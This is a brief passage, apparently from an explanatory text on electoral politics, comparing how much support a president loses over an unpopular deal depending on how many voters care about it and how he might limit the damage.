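The deal is equally unpopular in both cases, but the loss is four times as large when more people care about the deal. The second case also leaves out voters who opposed the deal from the start and now care enough to switch, and supporters who might switch the other way. A president who signed such a deal could therefore limit the damage by defending it or by keeping the campaign focused on something else.
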